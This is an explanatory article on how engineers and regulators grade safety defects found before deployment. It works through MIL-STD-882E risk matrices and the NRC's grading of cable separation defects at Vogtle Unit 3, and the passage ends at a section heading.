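# How to grade the severity of safety defects found before deployment

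## What it means to grade a defect that has harmed nobody

Engineers and regulators grade safety defects, for example as "critical" or "minor", to tell others how seriously to take them. The grade can determine which repair comes first, who has to approve the product's use, and whether the maker's working methods need a review. Many graded defects have hurt nobody, because an inspector or tester found them before the product left the factory or laboratory. At Vogtle Unit 3, a nuclear reactor in the US state of Georgia, inspectors graded cable defects before the reactor had fuel. Developers of artificial intelligence face the same task when they find flaws in a model before release.

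A flaw like this is a latent defect: it is present in a product or system but has not yet caused harm or failure. Once an inspector, tester or evaluator has recorded it, it is a finding. The trouble with grading one starts from the usual definition of risk:

risk = severity × likelihood

Severity is how bad the consequence would be if the defect took effect. Likelihood is the chance of that consequence over a stated period or amount of use. Suppose a builder finds a crack in a reactor's coolant pipe and replaces the pipe before anyone loads fuel. The crack can no longer hurt anybody, so its likelihood and risk are both zero. The risk from a misprinted label caught at the printer's is also zero, but nobody treats the two defects as equal. Anyone who grades the crack as more serious must be grading something other than the harm they now expect. The two obvious candidates are the severity alone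 and the risk there would have been if nobody had found the crack.

### Severity, risk, significance and priority

Grading by severity can put defects in the opposite order from grading by risk. For example, an industrial machine might have two faults. Fault A could cause an explosion costing $20 million, with a chance of one in ten million over the machine's life. Fault B could wreck a gearbox at a cost of $200,000, with a chance of one in twenty. By severity, A is a hundred times worse. By risk, A comes to $2 per machine ($20 million × 0.0000001) and B to $10,000 ($200,000 × 0.05), so B is five thousand times worse. Once the maker repairs both faults before delivery, both risks fall to zero and no longer rank one fault above the other.

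The right order depends on who is asking. A manager with money for one repair should probably fix B. An inspector who wants to know whether the design office can let an explosion hazard through should look at A. The inspector should also look at A because nobody can observe a one-in-ten-million chance in a test programme, so the $2 figure comes from analysis that may be wrong.

The US Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), keeps severity and likelihood separate until the last step. It defines severity as the "magnitude of potential consequences of a mishap", a mishap being an unintended event that kills, injures or does damage. A hazard therefore has a severity as soon as somebody sees it in a drawing. NASA's *Software Non-conformance or Defect Management Activity Overview* defines severity slightly differently, by how much a defect disrupts either the work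 of building the software or its use, so a defect can be severe merely because it delays the project. IEEE (2009), the engineers' professional body, offered a single classification of software anomalies for use whenever in the life cycle they arose or were found. It made that standard inactive in March 2020.

Regulators often want a single overall grade for a finding, its significance. This grade may combine severity with likelihood, the number of people affected, or the state of the developer's processes. A defect that did no harm can still get a high grade if it shows that the people who should have caught it were not looking. NASA addresses the same concern differently, by requiring its project managers to assess the process behind every high-severity software defect to learn why it occurred and prevent more.

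Priority is the order in which people plan to fix defects. An article on CMCrossroads, a site for software developers, gives the example of two colleagues arguing over a bug that forces users to update a driver. Both are right, because one is judging priority by how much the business needs the fix, and the other is judging severity by how bad the bug is technically. A severe bug is often urgent too, but not always.

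Hayes, Cohen and Ferguson (2014), in *Risk Priority Number*, warn that when an organisation has only a severity field, people negotiate the severity rating until it matches the importance they already had in mind. They propose a score that combines severity, occurrence (how often users meet the defect and how long recovery takes) and detection, which rises as the malfunction gets harder to notice in use. They test it on sample data with thirty defect reports from three users and a budget of 3,000 lines of code for the next release. The highest-scoring defect, at 2,000, was fifth on its own user's list, while the defect that another user ranked first scored 400. Fixing defects in order of score removes about 40% of the total risk in the first release but covers only three of the nine defects that users ranked in their top three. Fixing them in the users' order covers six of the nine and, on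 the same figures, removes a little under 30% of the risk.

### Four things that people call exposure

Likelihood has to be stated for a given amount of use. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), tells its safety analysts that a hazard's probability has no meaning until they attach it to a specific exposure period, such as a number of hours, a number of events, or a lifetime of service. Exposure in this sense means the amount of use, which for an unreleased product lies in the future.

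In retrospect, exposure to a defect can mean the number of people it affected, the number of units that left the factory, or the length of time it was present. A long time may matter little, since a bad weld can lie in a storage yard for three years with nobody near it. All three are facts about the past that an investigator can look up. In the strict sense, exposure covers only the people, units or time actually subjected to the defect.

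A defect found before release has exposed no users, but it may have exposed test pilots and technicians, who work with unfinished equipment. The Department of Defense has a separate term, event risk, for the risk that a hazard poses during a particular test, demonstration or delivery to the field.

Reach is another matter. It is how far the defect would or could have got towards users had nobody found it when they did. No record contains it, because it describes something that did not happen, and to estimate it somebody has to assume which of the remaining checks would have worked. The chance that the defect would have passed every one of them and reached users is its escape probability. A check that was already on the schedule before release, and would probably have caught the defect, is a backstop. With these terms the risk at the moment of discovery becomes

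risk at discovery = severity × likelihood of harm once in use × escape probability

Fault B shows how much the last term can change the result. If the machine had shipped with the fault, the expected loss would have been $10,000. But suppose one human inspection still remained when the fault was found. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. If that range holds for the inspection (an assumption, since the figure covers human error in general), the expected loss at discovery is between $10 and $1,000. An assessor who ignores the inspection would therefore put the expected loss at $10,000, while one who assumes the lowest error rate would put it at $10. The lower range also assumes that nobody would have cancelled the inspection and that the inspector would have been told to open the gearbox.

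### How MIL-STD-882E grades a hazard before anyone meets it

MIL-STD-882E is a good, simple model because engineers apply it from the design stage onwards. Its text dates from 2012, but GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version, Change 1 of 27 September 2023, as current, and the Arnold complex's rules of May 2026 still cite it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported for the Pentagon, in *MIL-STD-882E*, that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would follow only if a working group recommended it and the department's standardization council approved it.

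An assessor first works out what mishap the hazard could lead to and places that mishap in one of four severity categories. A mishap qualifies for a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria. The 2012 text also has environmental criteria, which range from irreversible significant damage to minimal impact.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
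| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Under $100,000 |

The assessor then picks a probability level. If good data exist, the probability is the number of mishaps, actual or expected, divided by a stated amount of exposure, such as flight hours, missile firings or the life of one item. Otherwise, the assessor uses verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level. The numerical ranges below are the standard's examples.

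| Probability level | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
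| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Fault A falls in cell 1E, rated Medium, and fault B falls in cell 3B, rated Serious. The order is still reversed, but a 5,000-to-1 gap has shrunk to one risk level.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the drawings for a new aircraft run a hydraulic line close to a hot exhaust duct. A leak there could start a fire and kill a crew member, so the reviewer can grade the severity as Catastrophic without waiting for a fire. If comparable aircraft have had two such fires in 10,000 aircraft lifetimes, the probability is Remote, and the matrix gives Serious. The reviewer can do all of this before anyone has built the aircraft, and the exposure used in the calculation is a lifetime of future flying.

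Then the designers move the hydraulic line away from the duct, which puts the hazard at level F. Severity no longer affects the rating at that level, so a hazard that could have killed the crew and one that could have bruised a thumb are both rated Eliminated. The cracked pipe and the misprinted label posed the same problem, and the standard handles it by keeping two entries. Its hazard log must include the initial risk, which the Department of Defense defines as the first assessment of a hazard and calls a "fixed baseline". The hydraulic line therefore stays on record as a hazard that began at Serious and ended at Eliminated. Readers can use the later entry to judge whether the aircraft is safe and the earlier one to judge how bad the mistake was.

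The levels are coarse. A single death and the loss of a full transport aircraft are both Catastrophic. The Remote band covers a thousandfold range of probability, while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold range. The Arnold complex warns its analysts that the matrix has no consistent logarithmic scale, so a step down in severity and a step down in probability do not reduce risk by the same amount.

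An appendix gives different guidance for software defects, which is closer to the idea of reach. The assessor counts the independent safeguards, either interlocks or human actions, that still stand between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. Only safeguards in the running system count, so a test scheduled for next month does not lower the risk level.

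### Three questions for any grading scheme

Industries differ a good deal in how they handle defects that hurt nobody, and three questions bring the differences out:

1. What do the graders assume would have happened if nobody had found the defect?
2. What lowers the grade?
3. What do people use the grade for?

MIL-STD-882E seems to assume that the item will enter service and keep the hazard for its whole life, since most of the probability levels refer to the life of an item. But the standard defines probability only as the likelihood of a mishap, which would also allow an assessor to lower the estimate because later tests might catch the hazard.

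Changes to the product, such as a new design, an added safety device or a warning system, lower the current grade. Training, warning signs and protective equipment can lower it too, but they cannot move a hazard to Eliminated. Finding the hazard early does not by itself lower the grade, and the initial risk does not change.

The risk level is used mostly to determine who must sign. Before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the risk, and for High and Serious risks a representative of the users must also formally agree. The Arnold complex sends High risks to its commander. It relabels Serious risks as Medium and sends them to a group or division head, and it labels all lower risks Low and sends them to a squadron. Fault B would therefore be "Serious" in one document and "Medium" in the other, even though the gearbox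 is the same.

The standard also grades software to decide how much analysis and testing it needs. This grade, the software criticality index, combines severity with the degree of control the software has over the system, and leaves likelihood out of the initial assessment. The most critical functions get index 1. A low number means that engineers must spend more effort analysing and testing that part of the code, not that the design is unacceptable.

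## Vogtle Unit 3: cable defects graded before the reactor had fuel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, gives each finding a single grade, expressed as a colour, whereas MIL-STD-882E keeps two entries for a hazard. In 2021 the NRC had to grade several hundred wiring defects at Vogtle Unit 3, which was still under construction. In a press release that November, the NRC (2021) said that the public faced no increased risk, because the reactor held no fuel. It also announced two findings of low to moderate safety significance and closer oversight of the project.

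### How the defects came to light

Unit 3 is an AP1000, a Westinghouse design. Its safety-related electrical equipment, called Class 1E, is split into four divisions so that a single event cannot disable all of it. This works only if each division's cables stay apart from those of the other divisions and from the plant's ordinary wiring. Otherwise, an arc in an ordinary cable could disturb the safety cable beside it. Southern Nuclear Operating Company, which holds the licence, had committed to a 1981 IEEE separation standard for its raceways, the trays and conduits that carry cables. Inside cabinets, it had to leave a one-inch gap.

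According to the NRC's special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), the company discovered the problems gradually. In July 2020 its staff found badly seated nuts on six battery racks. An internal investigation completed that December found that employees had seen several such faults and corrected them as "work in progress" without filing reports, so nobody noticed the trend. Checks in November and December produced 57 reports of cables that were too close together. The company issued a stop-work order in March 2021, and by late April its investigators had found about 600 discrepancies in 22 systems. Quality-control inspectors had approved 26 of the work packages involved, some as early as 2019, without noticing anything wrong. The investigators blamed a construction culture in which people did not follow or enforce standards.

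On 20 April 2021, NRC inspectors examined two switchgear cabinets for the reactor coolant pumps and found safety cables tied together with ordinary ones. Southern Nuclear then checked all sixteen such cabinets, eight for the pumps and eight for reactor trip, the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. It found cable separation faults in every one. Because all four divisions had the same problem, the NRC treated it as a potential common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several backups.

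### How the NRC grades a defect at an operating reactor

For an operating reactor, the NRC looks at how much a defect raised the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that would damage the fuel in the reactor. Analysts estimate this frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of triggering events, such as pipe breaks and power cuts, with the chances that the safety systems fail to respond. They run the model once for the plant in its normal state and once assuming the defective equipment does not work, then take the difference.

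The NRC's *Construction Significance Determination Process* (2020), chapter 2519 of its inspection manual, takes the thresholds below from the scheme for operating reactors.

| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Under 1E-6 (one in a million) |
| White | Low to moderate | 1E-6 to 1E-5 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1E-5 to 1E-4 |
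| Red | High | Over 1E-4 (one in ten thousand) |

These are increases per year, so the result depends on how long the defect was present:

graded increase = increase while the defect is present × (days present ÷ 365)

The same fault, with the same possible accident, can get a different grade depending on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose a standby pump has a seized bearing, and the core damage frequency is 4E-5 a year higher while the pump cannot run. If the bearing seized 7 days before anyone noticed, the graded increase is 4E-5 × 7 ÷ 365, or about 7.7E-7, which is Green. After 30 days it is 3.3E-6, which is White, and after a full year it is 4E-5, which is Yellow.

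Often nobody knows when a defect began. Reactor risk analysts then commonly count half the time since the equipment last passed a test, which is the average if the failure was equally likely on any day in between. If the pump last ran properly 60 days before the discovery, they count 30 days and the finding is White. Analysts also usually cap the period at one year, to keep the score comparable with thresholds that are annual rates. With the cap, a bearing that had been seized for three years would score 4E-5 (Yellow) instead of 1.2E-4 (Red), because the second and third years add nothing to the grade.

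A reactor without fuel has spent no days at risk, so this formula would give zero for any defect in it. The cracked coolant pipe and the misprinted label would both be Green.

The NRC's staff originally planned to handle construction defects through ordinary enforcement, without colour grades. In December 2008 the commissioners told them to reconsider and look at a scheme like the one for operating reactors, and in March 2011 the commissioners ordered a trial. The resulting process applies until the NRC formally finds that a plant has met all its acceptance criteria. The company may then load fuel, and inspectors switch to the operating-reactor process.

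Both schemes use the same colours, but a construction colour describes how much assurance the NRC can have that the company is building the plant to its design, and has no core damage figure attached. White means a minimal reduction in that assurance, Yellow a significant reduction, and Red no assurance at all in the area concerned.

### What inspectors screen out first

Inspectors first discard minor issues. They send security findings to a separate procedure and leave wilful violations to ordinary enforcement. A finding that concerns only the content of a written programme is normally Green, but it is White if the programme leaves out something critical, the NRC has pointed out the omission before, and the company has had enough time to fix it.

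A finding about the plant itself is Green straight away if any of these conditions holds:

- Nobody can connect it with a particular system or structure.
- Engineers have accepted the item for use as it is, or it appears that they could do so without detailed analysis.
- The company shows with reasonable assurance that the system or structure would still do its job.
- Nobody has started to make, install or modify the hardware in that part of the system.
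- The work does not count as construction under the NRC's regulations.

Valves, steel, concrete or cables that workers have not yet installed, and that nobody can connect with a system or structure, also always screen Green. A batch of faulty cable in a warehouse is therefore Green, but the same cable could be rated Yellow once workers have run it through every division of the reactor's protection system. The reason seems to be practical, since graders can't look up how much the cable matters without knowing its system. Still, this rule is the closest the process comes to grading a defect less severely because it was caught early.

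### The columns: how much the system matters

Findings that get past the screening go into a matrix with four columns and four rows. The column depends on a quantity called risk achievement worth, the factor by which the core damage frequency would rise if a system did not work at all:

risk achievement worth = core damage frequency with the system failed ÷ normal core damage frequency

A system whose failure makes no difference has a value of 1. For the AP1000, the normal core damage frequency from events inside the plant is about 2.4E-7 a year, or one in about four million, which the NRC's staff rounded to 2.5E-7. The commissioners had asked for thresholds consistent with those for operating reactors, so the staff divided each colour threshold by this figure:

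1E-4 ÷ 2.5E-7 = 400

1E-5 ÷ 2.5E-7 = 40

1E-6 ÷ 2.5E-7 = 4

A system with a value above 400 goes in the High column, because its failure would add more than 1E-4 per year to the core damage frequency, enough for a Red finding at an operating reactor.

The division is slightly inaccurate because a factor of 400 includes the normal frequency, so the increase is only 399 times that frequency. The difference hardly matters at the top of the scale. At the bottom, a system with a value of 4 would add 3 × 2.5E-7, or 7.5E-7, which is a quarter below the threshold it is supposed to match.

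The thresholds would also differ for another design. If a reactor's normal core damage frequency were 1E-5, the High column would start at 10, and more of its systems would probably fall in that column. The NRC accepts this because its policy is that new designs with larger safety margins should have more operating flexibility.

A panel of risk specialists from the NRC and the industry assigned the AP1000's systems to columns, mostly by calculated value. They also considered factors that a model of the plant at full power leaves out. For example, the normal residual heat removal system matters very little at full power but more during a shutdown, so they put it in the Low column. They placed structures according to the equipment inside them.

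| Column | Risk achievement worth | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under 4 | Turbine building, radioactive waste building |
| Low | 4 to 40 | Service water system, annex building |
| Intermediate | 40 to 400 | Core make-up tanks, containment, Class 1E cable raceways |
| High | Over 400 | Reactor coolant system, protection and safety monitoring system, Class 1E power supply |

### The rows: how much of the system the defect could disable

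The row measures what the manual calls quality of construction. For a system, inspectors count trains, the parallel sets of equipment that back each other up. For a structure, they judge whether all, part or none of it is in doubt. The row and column together determine the colour.

| Row | Defect in a system | Defect in a structure | Very low | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
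| 4 | Row 3 defect that recurs | Row 3 defect that recurs | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
| 3 | Could impair all trains | No assurance that the structure would work | Green | Green | White | Yellow |
| 2 | Could impair several trains but not all | No assurance that one portion would work | Green | Green | Green | White |
| 1 | Could impair one train of several | Structure would have worked | Green | Green | Green | Green |

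A serious defect that recurs moves up one row. The NRC counts it as a recurrence only if the company has already taken corrective action and that action has had a reasonable chance to work.

Ten of the sixteen cells are Green, and a first offence can never be Red. That limit doesn't quite fit the way the staff derived the columns. They matched the operating thresholds to Row 4, where a failed system in the High column is Red. But a defect that could disable every train of such a system starts in Row 3, where it is Yellow. It reaches Row 4 only if the company lets it happen again, even though the physical consequences in a running plant would be the same both times.

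### Grading as if nobody had found the defect

Inspectors choose the row for a defect in a system by considering what the defect could reasonably be expected to impair "if left uncorrected". The derivation of 400 also assumes that the system has failed while the reactor is in commercial operation. The staff acknowledge that this is conservative but consider it reasonable given the constraints they faced. It is equivalent to setting the escape probability to one in the formula for risk at discovery. The staff also leave out the count of days, because the increase behind each column is calculated as if the system were always out of action.

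The NRC (2021) used the same conditional in its preliminary findings, published in August. If left uncorrected, the raceway defects would have prevented the plant from operating within the regulations, but at the time there was no fuel and no added risk to the public. These statements are compatible because the first is about what would happen if the reactor started up with the defects, and the second is about the plant while it was still under construction.

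One sentence in the manual says staff should consider whether a problem "would likely have led to" a latent defect that could have had safety consequences once the plant was running. An inspector could read "likely" as permission to consider the remaining checks, but none of the process's fourteen steps provides for this. The NRC addressed the question again in its 2026 rules for advanced reactors.

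Before loading fuel, Southern Nuclear still had to complete a list of inspections, tests and analyses and show that the plant met the acceptance criteria for each. The list included the separation of cables in raceways, and the company also planned final walkdowns of every room in the nuclear island, the group of buildings around the reactor. These checks could have caught the 600 discrepancies, though quality-control inspectors had already missed some of them.

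The NRC's inspectors determined that the faults inside the cabinets did not affect any item on the list. They also criticised the company for focusing its early search on the separation requirements on the list and overlooking panels and junction boxes. The cabinet faults therefore probably had a greater chance than the raceway defects of reaching an operating reactor, but the matrix does not account for that difference.

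### The preliminary grades

The raceway finding was about the company's failure, since 2019, to identify and correct its problems promptly. The special inspection team looked at how the faults had come about and did not evaluate each one separately. Raceways belong in the Intermediate column. The inspectors could not be reasonably sure that the raceways as a whole would keep the divisions apart, so the finding went into Row 3 and was graded White.

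The utility told the trade magazine ENR that Southern Nuclear had investigated the cables before the NRC's inspection began and had reported the problems itself (*NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*). This could not lower the colour, because neither the row nor the column depends on who found the defect.

The cabinet finding involved the protection and safety monitoring system, which starts an emergency shutdown, and the Class 1E power supply. Both are in the matrix's High column. Because the faults could affect every division, the matrix indicated a Yellow grade. In August the search for similar faults was not complete, so the NRC announced only that the grade would be higher than Green.

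The inspectors also issued a third finding, rated Green. They had found loose bolts on cable trays, wrong clamps and badly seated nuts in raceways that have to withstand an earthquake, and quality control had accepted every example. Southern Nuclear had broken the same kind of rule, and its checks had failed in the same way, but its analysis showed that the affected parts would still have worked because the design was conservative and redundant.

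### Southern Nuclear's five objections

The company replied in writing on 5 October 2021. The NRC staff summarised and answered its objections in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021), the 17 November letter that made the grades final.

Southern Nuclear argued that the two findings were examples of one deficiency, so the NRC should not count them twice. The NRC staff disagreed because the findings involved different regulations and were discovered separately. The raceway finding was about failing to record and correct problems, while the cabinet finding was about failing to install cables according to the design. The company began finding the raceway problems in November 2020, and NRC inspectors found the cabinet wiring in April 2021.

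The company also objected to the row for the raceways. Its first search had found faulty separation in only 7% of the installed population, and only about 22% of the installations in a sample of work packages had completed a quality-control inspection. It argued that only a portion of the structure was affected, which would mean Row 2 at most and lower the finding from White to Green. The staff replied that both percentages used data only through the end of April 2021 and left out the separation faults found since, as well as all the structural and seismic faults. Faults had been found in all four divisions, so the finding stayed in Row 3.

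This seems a fair answer to the figures, but it doesn't really settle what counts as a "portion". A 7% fault rate spread over four divisions may be more dangerous than a 25% rate in only one, since the divisions exist to back each other up. But this reasoning isn't in the row for structures, and the staff had in effect borrowed the test that the manual uses for trains.

Southern Nuclear also objected to the column used for the cabinets. It wanted the wiring treated as a problem with the raceways' separating function and placed in the Intermediate column, where Row 3 gives White. The staff kept it in the High column because the faults were in panels that served high-risk systems. The NRC's manual supports this decision because inspectors must use the higher value when a defect in a less important system affects a more important one.

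Finally, the company submitted a probabilistic risk assessment to show that the cabinet finding should be Green, and argued that a failure modes and effects analysis showed the separation problems also had very low significance. These two objections were the most successful, but neither resulted in a Green finding.

Both sides argued about what the defects would have done in a running plant. At least in the NRC's summary, none of the five arguments was that the reactor had no fuel or that later checks would have caught the wiring defects.

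### Why the Yellow became a White

The NRC staff conceded that the matrix could overstate the severity of the cabinet finding. Risk achievement worth assumes that a system has failed under all conditions, but the cabinet wiring had not failed. A safety cable that touches an ordinary one still carries its signal, and the contact causes a problem only if the ordinary cable develops a fault that spreads to the safety cable. The NRC therefore treated Yellow as an upper bound.

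To find a grade below that bound, the staff turned to Appendix M of the manual, which allows them to use judgement when the normal method cannot give a reasonable estimate within the 90-day target. Under it, managers consider which layers of protection the deficiency weakened, how much other equipment it affected and whether the company's repairs are likely to work. They also consider how long the deficiency lasted and whether anyone missed a chance to find it. The duration is used here as evidence about the company's checks, rather than as a measure of how long a reactor ran with the defect.

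The staff thought Southern Nuclear's model was conservative and its method had merit. But they were unsure about the data on how often cables fail, whether one cause could affect several divisions at once, and safety functions that the company's evaluation had not explicitly discussed. Because of these uncertainties, they concluded that a reduction of "two or more orders of magnitude" from the upper bound was not justified, and a review panel settled on White.

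The two orders of magnitude come from the operating-reactor thresholds. Yellow ends at 1E-4 and Green at 1E-6, so a finding at the top of Yellow has to shrink by a factor of 100 to become Green, but only by a factor of 10 to become White. Suppose complete failure of the equipment would add 1E-4 a year. The chance that an ordinary cable fault would disable the equipment when the reactor needed it must then be below one in 100 for a Green finding, while one in 10 is enough for White. This translation is rough because construction colours carry no official numbers, but it shows what the company had to prove with uncertain data on cable faults.

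The argument for the reduction depends on the difference between a system that has failed and one that another fault could cause to fail. It would have applied equally if the inspectors had found the wiring after the reactor had been running for a year.

### One division instead of four

On 20 October 2021, four weeks before the final letter, NRC inspectors found two more places in Unit 3 where safety cables and ordinary cables were less than an inch apart. Both places were inside a transformer panel that served division C of the Class 1E power supply. The NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3 4Q/2021 Performance Summary* lists this finding as Green.

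The panel finding is closely comparable to the one for the sixteen cabinets. In both cases, the company had broken the same one-inch rule in the same installation specification, the power supply was in the High column, and the reactor still had no fuel. But the panel could impair only one train of a system with several, which put the finding in Row 1, where everything is Green. The cabinets affected all of the divisions, so that finding went into Row 3 and had a Yellow upper bound. The panel finding was Green instead only because the other three divisions would still have been available.

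The defect repeated an earlier mistake, in a year when Southern Nuclear was already looking for such mistakes. The inspectors blamed the lack of a quality control process to verify that workers had dealt with all the separation faults in the panel. A recurrence would have moved the panel up to Row 2, which is White in the High column. But under the manual's definition, a defect counts as a recurrence only if the company has already finished its corrective action, and Southern Nuclear's was still under way.

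Several small faults do not necessarily make a finding more severe. The NRC graded another raceway finding Green, although it covered five examples, because each could impair only one train.

### What the colours were for

The NRC uses the colours of construction findings to decide how closely to supervise a company. Under the construction oversight process set out in its *Detailed cROP Description*, a plant with only Green findings gets the standard inspections and an annual public meeting. White findings bring extra inspections and require the company to correct the underlying problems. A single Red finding leads to a meeting with the agency's most senior staff and an improvement plan, and may lead to a formal order. If performance becomes unacceptable, construction has to stop.

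The two White findings moved Unit 3 into the NRC's Regulatory Response Column, backdated to 1 July 2021. The company received a notice of violation for each finding and had to prepare for a supplemental inspection, which took place in March 2022. The NRC's inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, identifies the root cause as the project leaders' failure to fully apply the quality requirements for installing Class 1E equipment. The inspectors were satisfied with the company's completed and planned corrective actions and closed both findings. The plant returned to normal oversight on 1 April.

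On 3 August 2022, the NRC authorised Southern Nuclear to load fuel (NRC, 2022). The two White findings had stopped counting towards the plant's oversight four months earlier, so they affected that oversight only while the reactor had no fuel.

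## Counting the checks a defect had still to pass

At Vogtle, the NRC graded the wiring defects as if nobody would ever have found them, and the inspections still on the schedule did not affect the colour of the finding. Under the newer rules in the NRC's *Dispositioning Advanced Power Reactor Construction Noncompliances* (2026), chapter 2571 of its inspection manual, such inspections can make a finding Green. The chapter took effect on 5 February 2026 and covers small modular reactors, microreactors and large reactors with enhanced safety features. It lists the AP1000, Vogtle's design, as an example of these large reactors, so the NRC would use the chapter for a new plant of that design.

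### Three functions instead of a risk model

The old matrix sorted systems by how much their failure would raise the core damage frequency, and estimating that requires a risk model of the design. Chapter 2571 has to work for many designs, including reactors not cooled by water, and it tells staff not to ask a builder for a risk assessment. Inspectors instead consider three fundamental safety functions: controlling how much heat the reactor generates, removing that heat, and keeping radioactive material inside.

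| Colour | What the defect would do if left uncorrected |
|---|---|
| Yellow | The plant could not fulfil two or more of the three functions |
| White | The plant could not fulfil one of the functions |
| Green | Equipment would lose a safety function, but the plant would still fulfil all three |

A finding is also Green if nobody has started to make or install the hardware, or if the defect affects only a feature that protects against hazards such as fires and floods. Finally, a finding is Green if a scheduled quality check would have caught the defect.

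The table has no Red, and a repeated defect no longer moves up a row. Most defects in a single component will be Green, because designers normally provide another way to do the same job. The plant loses the third function only if it can no longer hold the fission products from used fuel, so a leak from a purification system that contains traces of them does not count.

Before using the table, inspectors screen out minor problems. A defect is more than minor if it stops safety-significant equipment from working or leaves real doubt about whether it would work. If only a detailed analysis could settle that doubt, the NRC tells inspectors to treat the defect as more than minor rather than do the analysis. An enforcement review panel must then approve any White or Yellow grade.

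### When a later check makes a finding Green

The NRC's term for a scheduled check of this kind is a quality assurance backstop. It earns credit on three conditions:

1. The builder has defined the check reasonably well or has put it in a procedure.
2. The check will take place before the plant gets its operating licence or, for a plant licensed in the same way as Vogtle, before the NRC finds that it has met all its acceptance criteria.
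3. The check can detect the defect with a reasonable degree of certainty.

Suppose an inspector finds a valve wired backwards, so that the command to close it opens it. If a written procedure requires someone to operate that valve before the plant gets its licence, the test should expose the fault, so the finding is Green. If the inspector instead finds that a welder used the wrong filler metal on a pipe, a pressure test gets no credit even if one is scheduled, because the pipe could pass it and still corrode through ten years later. A test during start-up, after workers have loaded the fuel, also gets no credit, because it comes too late.

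The table gives all-or-nothing credit for later checks, so a backstop makes the finding Green whatever the defect would have done. A fault that would defeat all three functions gets the same colour as one that would disable a single pump, if both still had a suitable test to pass. The formula for risk at discovery instead multiplies each risk by the probability that the defect escapes the check, which is small for a good check. If each test misses one fault in fifty, both risks fall by a factor of fifty and the ratio between them stays the same.

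### Defects that the builder finds itself

Builders get even more credit for finding their own mistakes. A defect that a company finds and corrects through its quality assurance programme is rated minor, which is below Green. The NRC does not usually document such defects or take formal enforcement action over them. The company must have handled the defect under its own procedures and either fixed it or made proper plans to do so.

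The rule does not apply if the problem:

- had an actual safety or security consequence,
- interfered with the NRC's ability to oversee the project,
- may have been wilful, or
- is a violation that has no connection with a construction finding.

A company that tells the NRC it has met an acceptance criterion when it has not would fall under the second exception. A company also gets no credit for identifying a defect that becomes apparent on its own, for example when a worker's radiation alarm goes off. If a company has recorded a defect but an NRC inspector discovers a significant weakness in how the company classified, evaluated or corrected it, the inspector counts as the one who identified the defect.

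The NRC gives as its reason that self-identified and corrected defects "pose no radiological risk to public health and safety". That doesn't explain the rule, because a corrected defect in a reactor without fuel poses no radiological risk, whoever found it. The NRC gives a better reason elsewhere in the chapter, when it says that it expects and encourages companies to find and correct their own problems. Companies may look less hard if every discovery counts against them. Whether the builder or an NRC inspector caught a defect is also evidence of how well the builder's checks work.

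### Vogtle under the new rules

The grades in the right-hand columns below come from an exercise. They are not NRC decisions, and inspectors could read the rules differently.

| Vogtle finding | Grade at the time | Grade under chapter 2571 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to identify and correct raceway defects | White | Probably Green | Required inspections covered cable separation in raceways |
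| Safety and ordinary cables together in sixteen cabinets | White, reduced from Yellow | Green to Yellow | Depends on what the wiring "would" have done |
| Loose bolts, wrong clamps and badly seated nuts | Green | Green | The parts would have worked, but it took analysis to show this |
| Cables too close together in one division's panel | Green | Green | The other three divisions were available |

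Southern Nuclear's own investigators found about 600 discrepancies, and most would probably be minor if graded one at a time. But the raceway finding was about the company's failure to identify and correct its problems promptly. NRC inspectors could fairly claim to have identified this failure, so the finding would reach the table. It has a plausible backstop there, because the inspections required before fuel loading included cable separation in raceways, and the company planned a walkdown of every room in the nuclear island. An inspector might still refuse the credit under the third condition, since quality control had already approved 26 of the work packages involved.

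The cabinets are harder to grade. NRC inspectors found the first two, so the company can't claim to have discovered them. The faults inside the cabinets did not affect any of the required inspections, and there was no backstop unless the walkdown procedure told people to open the doors. The colour then depends on how inspectors interpret "would" in the new table, which covers what a defect "would" prevent. Under the old process, they considered what it could reasonably be expected to impair. The safety cables still worked, so on a literal reading the plant would have fulfilled all three functions and the finding is Green. If inspectors assume that electrical faults spread to every division of the shutdown system, the plant loses control of heat generation and the finding is White. If they assume that the plant could not remove heat either, it is Yellow. The staff could also use their judgement,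 as they did in 2021, and would probably choose White again.

If Southern Nuclear's staff had opened the cabinets a week earlier, recorded the wiring faults and planned the repairs, the finding would have been much easier to grade. It would have been minor, even though the wiring and the possible accident would have been the same.

The rule on self-identified defects can also hide a trend, as unreported repairs did at Vogtle. Under chapter 2571, workers may sometimes correct a defect immediately without entering it into a tracking system, depending on the activity and the defect's importance to safety. This saves a lot of paperwork on trivial faults, but several hundred small corrections can be the best evidence of a problem with how people are working, and only a record would reveal them.

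### What the NRC took from Vogtle

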